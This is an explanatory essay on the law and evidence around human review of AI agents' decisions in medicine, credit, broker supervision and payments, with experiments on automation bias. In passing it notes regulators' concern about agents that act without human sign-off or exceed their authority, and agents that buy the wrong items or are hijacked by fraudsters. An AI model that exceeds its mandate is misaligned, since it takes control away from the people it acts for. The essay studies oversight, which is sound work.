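Utah can waive only its own rules. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. According to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, scholars have raised the same doubts about Utah's prescription renewals, because federal law on misbranded drugs requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe.

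Under FDA guidance, Nolla's app appears to be a medical device. The app analyses images of a patient's face for a medical purpose, and once the physician steps back, it gives its recommendations to patients rather than professionals. Either feature is enough to disqualify it from the software exemption. The agency may still choose not to act against such apps. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, July 2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme, even though federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions. The agency could change its position without any change in the law.

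## Finance: credit decisions and payment approval

Financial law involves people in decisions through three requirements that are easy to confuse. Unlike medical law, it seldom reserves a decision for a licensed profession.

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan to buy a used car. The law might require an employee of the lender to decide on her application, or it might let software decide but require an employee to review the decision if she asks. When she pays the dealer, the law might also require her to authorise the payment herself. Her fingerprint on the phone shows the bank that she agreed to pay that dealer, but nobody has judged whether the car is worth the money. An agent that collects the customer's approval therefore does not help the company meet a duty to have its own staff review a refusal, although people call both a "human in the loop".

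### A refused loan in the United States

The nurse moves 400 every month to her own savings account at another bank. The lender's agent reads her bank statements and mistakes the transfers for repayments on a loan she did not declare. The scoring model puts her below the pass mark, and the system refuses her at once.

In the United States, a lender doesn't need a human to make the final credit decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, allow both statistical scoring and a loan officer's judgment. They require the lender to notify an applicant it refuses, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This adverse action notice must either give specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she missed the minimum score or failed to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

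The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to derive reasons from a score. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those applicants averaged 55 points for income, 38 for time in their job and 60 for existing debts, while the nurse got 50, 30 and 20. Her shortfalls are 5, 8 and 40, so the notice should give her debts as the main reason.

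This works well for a scorecard that adds up separate points. It works less well for a model in which the factors interact, or for an agent that reads the statements and writes an opinion, because neither produces a separate score for each factor. The lender then has to estimate how much each factor mattered, and different methods can rank the reasons differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the statute and the regulation themselves require specific reasons.

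The nurse's letter might cite "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. Since she has no other loans, she may work out that something is wrong. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it. That does not help her, because the lender's own agent made the mistake. She could reapply, but the agent may misread the same transfers. She could also phone the lender to explain, and a sensible lender would listen, but neither statute requires anyone there to look at her application again.

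The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision. In the EU, that statement could be legally wrong, because under the SCHUFA judgment a bureau's score can itself be the decision.

### The same refusal in the European Union

If the nurse lives in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR allows a lender to refuse her by software alone only under one of the article's exceptions. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 other than mortgages, also lets her demand human intervention if the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data" (Article 18, as quoted on the legal site Lawplayer).

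The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in the GDPR. If a loan officer had read the agent's summary and agreed with it, the nurse would probably have no right to human intervention under the GDPR but would still have one under the directive. Lenders therefore cannot avoid the review by having an employee approve the refusal.

The right to human intervention under Article 18 lets a consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Lenders must inform consumers of this right, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes.

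When the nurse asks, an employee explains that the model found €400 a month in loan repayments. The nurse sends a statement from her savings account, and the employee can then correct the figure and approve the loan. The lender may still refuse for another lawful reason, and the directive allows it to lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay. Article 18 sets no minimum for how closely the employee must look at the file.

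For this kind of mistake, the European rule is clearly better, since it gives her someone who has to hear the correction. The American rule gives every refused applicant the reasons, or at least an offer of them, including those who would never think of demanding a review. A lender could reasonably follow both rules.

The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, and member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary laws (EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*, 2023). A directive, unlike a regulation, needs national law to become effective (Library of Congress' *European Union*, 2023), so the nurse's position depends on where she lives. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* reports that France finished adopting its laws in September 2025 and lists Slovakia as finished too. Denmark's parliament passed a law that was to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to Monthio's *CCD2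 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders*. Malta implements part of the directive through its financial regulator's rulebook for banks, according to Chambers' *Malta’s Transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II*.

Other countries were slower or vaguer. Ireland had still not published its legislation on 7 May 2026, when the law firm A&L Goodbody released *Consumer Credit Directive 2 (CCD2)*, an article urging lenders to prepare. In Germany, a draft bill included the directive's duties on assessing creditworthiness but did not specify the duty to explain a decision, according to a presentation by Muller. This could considerably weaken the right to an explanation, because an applicant who gets a vague one won't know what to correct.

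If a country missed the deadline, the nurse could not enforce Article 18 against a private lender, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. She would have to rely on the GDPR instead, and might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

### Brokers and the duty to supervise

US brokers face a looser requirement. Their main regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to make it comply with the law. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed the relevant exams, must review the firm's transactions. But the firm may choose which ones to examine in detail based on risk, so most trades can go through without anyone looking at them individually.

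The rules for marketing are stricter. A principal must generally approve a written message before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. This threshold is hard to apply when an agent rewords the same pitch for each of 500 clients. The firm could argue that it sent 500 separate letters, in which case personalising the pitch would have removed the requirement for human approval.

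AI agents were a new focus of FINRA's annual oversight report in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that the risks FINRA named include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or are hard to audit. The report's *GenAI* section suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do and "where to have 'human in the loop' agent oversight protocols", but leaves the answers to them.

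In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post of 27 January 2026, FINRA describes agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades with varying degrees of human oversight, and asks firms for feedback. According to Orrick's summary of the post, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026), FINRA also said that agents lack human judgment and tacit knowledge.

These publications are guidance and create no new duties. Law firms have read them more strongly than they are worded. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that a firm's obligations "shift materially" once its AI takes actions instead of only generating content. This probably predicts what examiners will ask about, but FINRA says only that firms "may wish to consider" such matters.

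An agent that places 3,000 orders a day could not wait for a person to approve each one, and US rules on automated trading already allow for this. Brokers with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders above set limits before they reach the market, because no person could react in time. Since 2017, FINRA has also required the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to register and pass an exam, so the accountable person does their work before trading starts. An employee who writes a trading agent's instructions arguably designs its strategy in the same way.

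### How a European customer approves a payment

The EU's payment rules concern the customer's approval. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must apply strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which is binding. For an online purchase, it works like this:

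1. The bank makes the customer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The customer supplies at least two elements of different kinds: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint.
3. The system generates a code that works once and only for that amount and that payee.
4. The bank checks the code against the payment. If anyone has changed the amount or the payee, the code is invalid.

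Lawyers call the link between the code and the payment "dynamic linking". It prevents a thief who intercepts the code for a €280 payment to a tyre shop from using that code to send themselves €2,800.

### Buying tyres while the customer sleeps

On Monday, the nurse tells her shopping agent to buy a set of winter tyres as soon as it finds one for under €300. At three o'clock on Thursday morning, it finds a set for €280 at a shop she has never heard of. She is asleep and can't authenticate the payment, and she could not have done so on Monday because it had no amount or payee yet.

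The agent can wait until she wakes up and approves the payment on her phone. This satisfies the law and gives her a real choice, but she might lose the offer.

The agent's payment might also be exempt from authentication. Banks may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, within a running limit, for payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. The tyre purchase could fit only the exemption for payments that the bank's real-time analysis rates as low-risk, which can cover up to €500 if the bank's fraud rate is low enough. But the analysis must look for abnormal spending and unusual information about the device or software, so a purchase that an agent makes at three in the morning might well fail it. Even if an exemption applies, the bank can still require authentication.

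The regulation allows one code for a batch of payments, but the customer has to approve the total and the specific payees. That would work for a nurse who had already chosen her shops, but choosing them is most of what she wanted the agent to do.

An agent that knew the customer's password and controlled her phone might be able to authenticate for her by producing a valid code. But customers must take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and the rule that the payer must be aware of the amount and payee makes little sense if only her software receives that information. A fraudster who hijacked the agent would also have everything needed to empty her account.

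Another idea is to treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), like a subscription charge, for which the customer authenticates once at the start. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this fails under the EU's planned payment reform because the test is who triggers the payment, and a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered it. The customer must also give the standing permission to the merchant, whereas the nurse gave hers to the agent. She could give such a permission to one particular tyre shop, but not to whichever shop turns out to be cheapest. The law firm Ashurst likewise concludes that authentication is necessary when an agent initiates a payment for someone or sets up a merchant's mandate.

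Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* calls the existing rules poorly suited to agents that make several transactions by themselves, because legislators designed them for payments that humans initiate. This is true, but the rules also protect people. If a fake shop tricks the agent, a prompt showing an unfamiliar payee gives the nurse a chance to notice. A permission limited to tyres, €300 and one week might protect her nearly as well against large losses while matching what she wants. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card-payment standards body EMVCo is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Under current EU law, however, such a permission does not replace authentication.

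### When the agent buys the wrong thing

If the nurse taps "approve" and the tyres turn out to be the wrong size, she has still authorised the payment. The bank owes her nothing, and her complaint is against the shop or perhaps the agent's provider. Her approval shows only that she accepted the amount, €280, and the shop's name, and the authentication screen isn't required to show her anything else.

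Liability is less clear if the agent pays under an exemption and gets the nurse's instructions wrong, for instance by buying two sets instead of one. An EU bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The nurse would claim a refund because she authorised only one set, and the bank would object that she had authorised the agent. Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions. Freshfields (2026) adds that payment providers need to work out whether they can check an agent's payments against the payer's instructions. Such disputes may still be rare, since agent payments in the EU were only at the pilot stage in March, according to Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026).

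US law has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication, so the dispute there is mostly about who is liable after a payment has been made. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts. Under it, a transfer is generally not "unauthorised" if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Although software is not a person, the company that runs the agent is, so a bank could argue that a customer who handed over her login is liable for the agent's mistakes.

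### The EU reform and the UK's plans

The EU is about to replace its payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation is still a proposal but is very likely to pass. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest.

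The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the April compromise text of the reform, keeps the link to a specific amount and payee for online payments. It relaxes the rule for some recurring transfers, whose amounts may vary if the payer and payee have agreed when and why they can. An agent could manage an electricity bill this way, but not buy from a shop the customer has never dealt with.

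Customers would also be able to set spending limits for each payment method. If a customer raised a limit through an app or by phone, the new limit would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. The nurse could cap the agent's card at €300, which would limit the damage from a bad purchase but not prevent the purchase itself.

The more important rules for agents may come later, from the European Banking Authority, which has to draft the new exemptions. These exemptions may depend on fraud risk, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. None of these criteria is specific to agents, but an exemption for small purchases by an agent could probably be based on the amount and the risk. According to Sartor and Orban's *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, the authority's main package of standards is due 12 months after the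 regulation enters into force.

The UK kept strong customer authentication when it left the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering the identity and delegated authority of agents in finance, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published guidance on existing obligations. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms whose agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions must identify which of those activities need the FCA's permission. So a company might need permission to offer the nurse an agent that finds and takes out her car loan, even if she approves every step.

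### Advance notice in India

Since 2019, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has developed rules that let customers authorise recurring payments in advance. The rules bind banks and other payment companies. The customer authenticates once, when setting up a standing authorisation for a particular merchant, and can set a maximum if the amounts will vary. Later payments of up to 15,000 rupees (roughly €150) need no authentication, and the limit is higher for some purposes, such as insurance premiums. But the customer's bank must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, and the customer can cancel it.

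This moves the customer from in the loop to on the loop. The notice makes the veto more useful than a two-second reminder during a purchase. This arrangement suits an agent that reorders medicine every month, but not one buying tyres in a one-day sale, because the sale would end before the notice period did.

In October 2025, the National Payments Corporation of India, the payment company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot that lets people shop through ChatGPT. It uses a feature that lets a customer set aside money for one merchant, which can then take several payments from it. The customer approves the merchant and the total in advance, and an agent can later choose what to buy and when.

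## When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a company whose agent recommends refusals has an incentive to claim that a person took part, and regulators and courts need a way to check. The tests they use in the EU, the UK and California overlap a good deal, but none specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

### The European guidelines and the Uber drivers

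The EU's data protection regulators set out their test for meaningful human involvement in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, known as WP251), which are not legally binding. Under WP251, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider "all the relevant data". The company should also record how far people take part in the decision, and at what stage.

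The Dutch regulator acknowledged in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. It published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

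The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's review process on 4 April 2023. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It argued that its software only made the initial finding and that two members of its risk team took the final decision. Its internal protocols required those employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information, so the process as written came close to what WP251 requires.

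The court still held that three of the four decisions were based solely on automated processing. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the result, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, writes that the court considered Uber's reviews "only a symbolic act".

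Uber relied on the same protocol for all four drivers, so the protocol cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The outcomes depended on evidence about each individual case. The US Tax Court takes almost the opposite approach to penalties, where a supervisor's signature is enough.

On the same day, the court ruled on a request by Ola drivers to see the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that the company kept on them. The court rejected the argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (a misleading title, since the drivers were asking for data). Access matters to the question of human involvement because a driver who doesn't know that a score exists can hardly argue that an employee merely copied it.

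The Dutch regulator's fine of almost €825 million on Uber is much better known but less informative about token human review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch regulator did not have to decide whether a reviewer had done enough. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext, and has appealed.

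### The British and Californian tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made meaningful human involvement a statutory test. The relevant provisions apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the reform as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A British company may now let software make most significant decisions alone, as long as the company informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restriction concerns sensitive data, such as health records. Most companies therefore no longer need meaningful human involvement for a decision to be lawful, but without it they owe these safeguards.

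The Act does not list what makes human involvement meaningful. It requires only that anyone judging this consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Under Article 22D, a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

The details are in draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

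- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the company should record how the reviewer took part. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The guidance was still not final in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its products on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

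California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding rules. State officials approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, as Rijo reports. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An employee who may overrule the software only by following a fixed table does not have that authority.

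### Five conditions, each of which can fail alone

Together, these tests describe meaningful involvement as review by someone who has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result, and who actually considers the case.

WP251, the ICO's draft and the Californian rules all cover authority, competence, information and consideration, but they differ on competence. California requires skill in using the output, and the ICO emphasises understanding the system. Neither expressly requires knowledge of the subject, so an expert in credit models who knew nothing about housing benefit might qualify as a reviewer. WP251 is broader because it requires the competence to change the decision. The UK Act names none of the five conditions, and the Uber ruling depended mainly on whether there was evidence of actual consideration. The ICO requires the review to come before the decision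 takes effect, but neither it nor the other tests expressly require enough time for it. There is a good argument that this requirement is implicit, since nobody can consider all the relevant data without time to read it, but a regulator would still have to work out how many minutes are enough.

Each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold. Suppose the clerk in the benefits office is well trained, has the whole file, reads it for half an hour and concludes that the agent is wrong. If she is only allowed to add a comment before the refusal goes out, she lacks authority. She could also have authority formally but not in practice. In 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that their employer would not penalise them for overriding the system, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019).

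A new clerk might have full authority and plenty of time but lack the competence to notice that the agent counts a repaid loan as income, even after reading everything. An experienced clerk would spot the mistake, unless her screen shows only a score and a recommendation.

Reviewers can lack enough time even where an organisation has formally done everything else. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, concluded that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. In one of its examples, described in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using it.

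Finally, a reviewer may have everything she needs and not use it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a review of recruitment tools, describes a hiring manager who can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a proper human decision. Most employers in the review believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence indicated otherwise.

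Researchers who study oversight add conditions that the legal tests mostly leave out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use a framework in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Someone too tired to concentrate lacks self-control, and someone with no motivation to find mistakes lacks suitable intentions. A lawyer could treat both as reasons why consideration fails, but an employer would have to fix the first with shorter shifts and the second with better incentives.

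### Seventy-two seconds a file

Suppose the clerk works 480 minutes a day, without a break, and the agent sends her 400 recommended refusals. She has 72 seconds for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can read only 48 that day. The other 352, or 88%, go out unread, regardless of her authority, training or good intentions.

If a clerk has eight hours to review 400 files that each take ten minutes to read, and she divides her time equally, she has 72 seconds per file, enough to read about an eighth of it. The office would need nine clerks to read every file in full in that time. If it bought the AI agent so that it could employ one clerk instead of nine, it cannot claim that she reads everything.

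An average of 72 seconds can be long enough, however. If 360 of the files were one-page forms that took a minute each, and the other 40 took three minutes each, she could read them all in 480 minutes. A regulator therefore needs to know how long the files take to read as well as how many there are.

Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the clerk can approve a refusal with one click but must write a justification to reverse it, which takes 15 minutes. Each reversal then uses the time she has for about twelve other files, so even a conscientious clerk will feel some pressure to let a doubtful refusal pass.

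Faas and colleagues gave participants in their design workshops a task similar to the clerk's, in that participants were told the rules required a human check. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better screens, not to measure how many errors people catch.

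### A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time

The override rate is the share of machine recommendations that human reviewers change. A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same low rate, as with the two leasing companies that both followed their agent 98% of the time.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 990 right. A reviewer who finds and corrects all ten mistakes has an override rate of 1%. A colleague who never opens a file but reverses ten recommendations at random to look diligent has the same rate. He has about a 90% chance of missing every mistake, and nearly all his reversals turn a right answer into a wrong one.

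Now suppose the agent gets only 900 of the 1,000 decisions right and a reviewer still changes just ten. At least 90 wrong decisions go through. The same 1% override rate is now evidence of poor review, so the rate means little until someone has measured the agent's accuracy independently, for instance by having experienced staff decide a sample of files without seeing its recommendations. A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either, because the agent may be inaccurate or the reviewer arbitrary. If regulators required a minimum override rate, companies could meet it by reversing good decisions.

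Read literally, WP251's phrase "actual influence on the result" would count against a reviewer who studied every file but changed nothing because she found that the agent was always right. A more sensible test is whether the result would have been different if the file had supported a different one. Consistent with this, the ICO said in 2019 that companies should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output. A careful reviewer who agrees with the agent 99% of the time should therefore pass if she can show how she assessed its output.

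### Reading only the agent's summary

A clerk with 72 seconds per file will be tempted to read the agent's summary instead. Reading only the summary is probably not enough under the Californian rules, because she must analyse other relevant information as well as the output. It is also hard to reconcile with WP251's reference to "all the relevant data". In 2019, the ICO also expected reviewers to consider all available input data and take additional factors into account.

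The practical objection is that the same agent writes both the summary and the recommendation. If the agent overlooked a medical certificate when it recommended refusal, it will probably leave the certificate out of the summary too. The summary will then support the recommendation, and comparing the two more carefully will only make the clerk more confident in the refusal.

A strict rule against summaries would go too far, though, because nobody can read 2,000 pages for each application. A clerk can reasonably claim to have considered the relevant data if she starts with the summary, checks the facts the refusal depends on against the original documents, and looks through the list of documents the agent did not use. Her claim is much weaker if she can open only the summary.

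### Checking one case in fifty

The ICO's draft says that ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient", because some decisions receive no check. An office might have a clerk spend 80 minutes reading eight of 400 files properly instead of hurrying through all of them. Only those eight applicants would have meaningful human involvement, provided that she reads their files before the refusals take effect.

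Sampling is still useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a daily sample of eight files will contain no mistakes on about 85% of days. Over 20 working days, the clerk reads 160 files and has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. But in that time the office has also sent out 7,840 unread refusals, and about 157 of them are wrong.

In the EU, the office would need one of Article 22's exceptions to decide the 392 files without reading them. In the UK, it could usually acknowledge that these decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. That may be better for applicants than pretending to review the files, which could deprive them of those safeguards.

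### What a regulator could ask for

A company's statement that it has a human in the loop is not evidence that the person's involvement is meaningful. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as a term for the habit of citing a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without explaining what the person does or what difference it makes.

Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies, and regulators can order it to hand over information. To check reviewers' authority, a regulator could ask for the rules on who may reverse a recommendation, and for examples of reversals and what happened to the employees who made them. If a reversal needs a manager's consent and an approval does not, the reviewer's authority is doubtful. Training certificates are weak evidence of competence, and it would be better to ask several reviewers to explain what the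 system tends to get wrong.

To check what information reviewers had, the regulator could ask to see the screen as it appeared on the day of a disputed decision, because the company may have improved it afterwards. The regulator could use staff rosters and daily case numbers to calculate how much time reviewers had for each case. Logs of how long each file stayed open would also help, mainly in identifying cases that were not properly reviewed. A refusal approved after two seconds was almost certainly not considered, but a file open for twenty minutes may have been left on the screen while the clerk was away.

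Actual consideration is the hardest condition to prove. Notes that mention a fact missing from the agent's summary are good evidence, as is a record of a conversation with the applicant, like the interview with the fourth Uber driver. Standard phrases that the agent drafted are very weak evidence. A regulator could also ask the company to mix invented files containing known mistakes into the reviewer's ordinary work. If she catches 36 of 40 planted mistakes and accepts nearly all the sound recommendations, her low override rate is no cause for concern. The company will find it hard to argue that she is making the decisions if she catches only three.

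## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes requires knowing which recommendations are wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give people recommendations they know to be right or wrong and count how often people follow each kind.

Most of these experiments look for automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring, quotes a standard definition of this bias as the use of a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to errors of commission or omission. The clerk in the benefits office commits an error of commission if she signs a refusal because the agent counted a repaid loan as income, although the bank statement in the file shows it was a loan. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't check for a medical certificate because the agent didn't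 flag that it was missing.

If the agent is right more often than the clerk, she has good reason to give its recommendation a lot of weight, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result. Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a bias. Her trust is justified if she accepts sound recommendations and rejects those that the file contradicts.

Reviewers may also follow the machine selectively, when its advice fits their prejudices. A clerk might accept every fraud warning about applicants with foreign names but look for innocent explanations when the warnings are about other applicants. Her overall record could look like that of a careful reviewer, so researchers can detect the problem only by comparing how she treats different groups.

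### When review reduces errors

Three numbers determine whether a reviewer makes a machine's decisions more accurate. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of wrong decisions after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the agent recommends 2,000 refusals and 5% of them, or 100, are wrong. The clerk catches 40% of these errors, which leaves 60. But she also reverses 3% of the 1,900 correct refusals, which adds 57 errors. The office ends up with 117 errors, or 5.85%, compared with the 100 it would have made by sending out the agent's refusals without review.

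Review reduces errors only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the chance that the reviewer changes a wrong output, and f is the chance that she changes a right one. When the machine is wrong 20% of the time, she has to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At 5% the ratio has to be more than 19, and at 1% more than 99. A reviewer who reduced errors with older software can therefore add errors when the software becomes more accurate, even if she works exactly as before.

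The formula counts all errors equally, but the law often treats some as worse than others. The clerk's 57 new errors give benefits to people who do not qualify, while the 40 she corrected would have left people without money they were owed. An office that considered a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong payment would still want her review. This is one argument for laws that require a clinician for refusals of care but not for approvals.

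### Reading the same knee scans twice

Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least 14 days apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and confidence level on the screen and once without. A random draw decided which came first. This crossover design shows what each clinician would have concluded from the same scan without the AI's advice.

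The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time on their own, and the AI was right about 91% of the time. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis were right 96.4% of the time. This was possible because the clinicians and the AI mostly made different mistakes. The AI and the unaided clinician were both wrong in only about 2% of readings.

The AI was wrong in 9.1% of the readings (e in the formula). The clinicians ended up with the right diagnosis in 67% of those readings, and with a wrong one in only 0.7% of the readings where the AI was right. Their review cut the error rate to 3.6%.

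The clinicians could have done better still by rejecting more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. On the scans that the AI got wrong, they were right about 77% of the time without it and about ten percentage points less often with it. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right unaided adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, and these readings made up 45.5% of all mistakes in the assisted round. The AI did the most damage when its estimate was uncertain. When it put the probability of a tear between roughly 5% and 53%, clinicians were less accurate with its help than without it.

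The researchers had shown the participants examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. They interviewed 20 participants afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Doctors may also become more confident without good reason. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. Their confidence rose even when the AI had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one, and the increase was unjustified in about a third of cases. An office will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they think independently.

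### Mammograms with planted mistakes

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) examines in detail an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had a much worse result. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI product but the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

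When the machine's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

Putting these results and those of the knee study into the formula shows how much the value of review can vary.

| Reviewers | Machine errors (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Errors after review |
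|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced mammogram readers | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced mammogram readers | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

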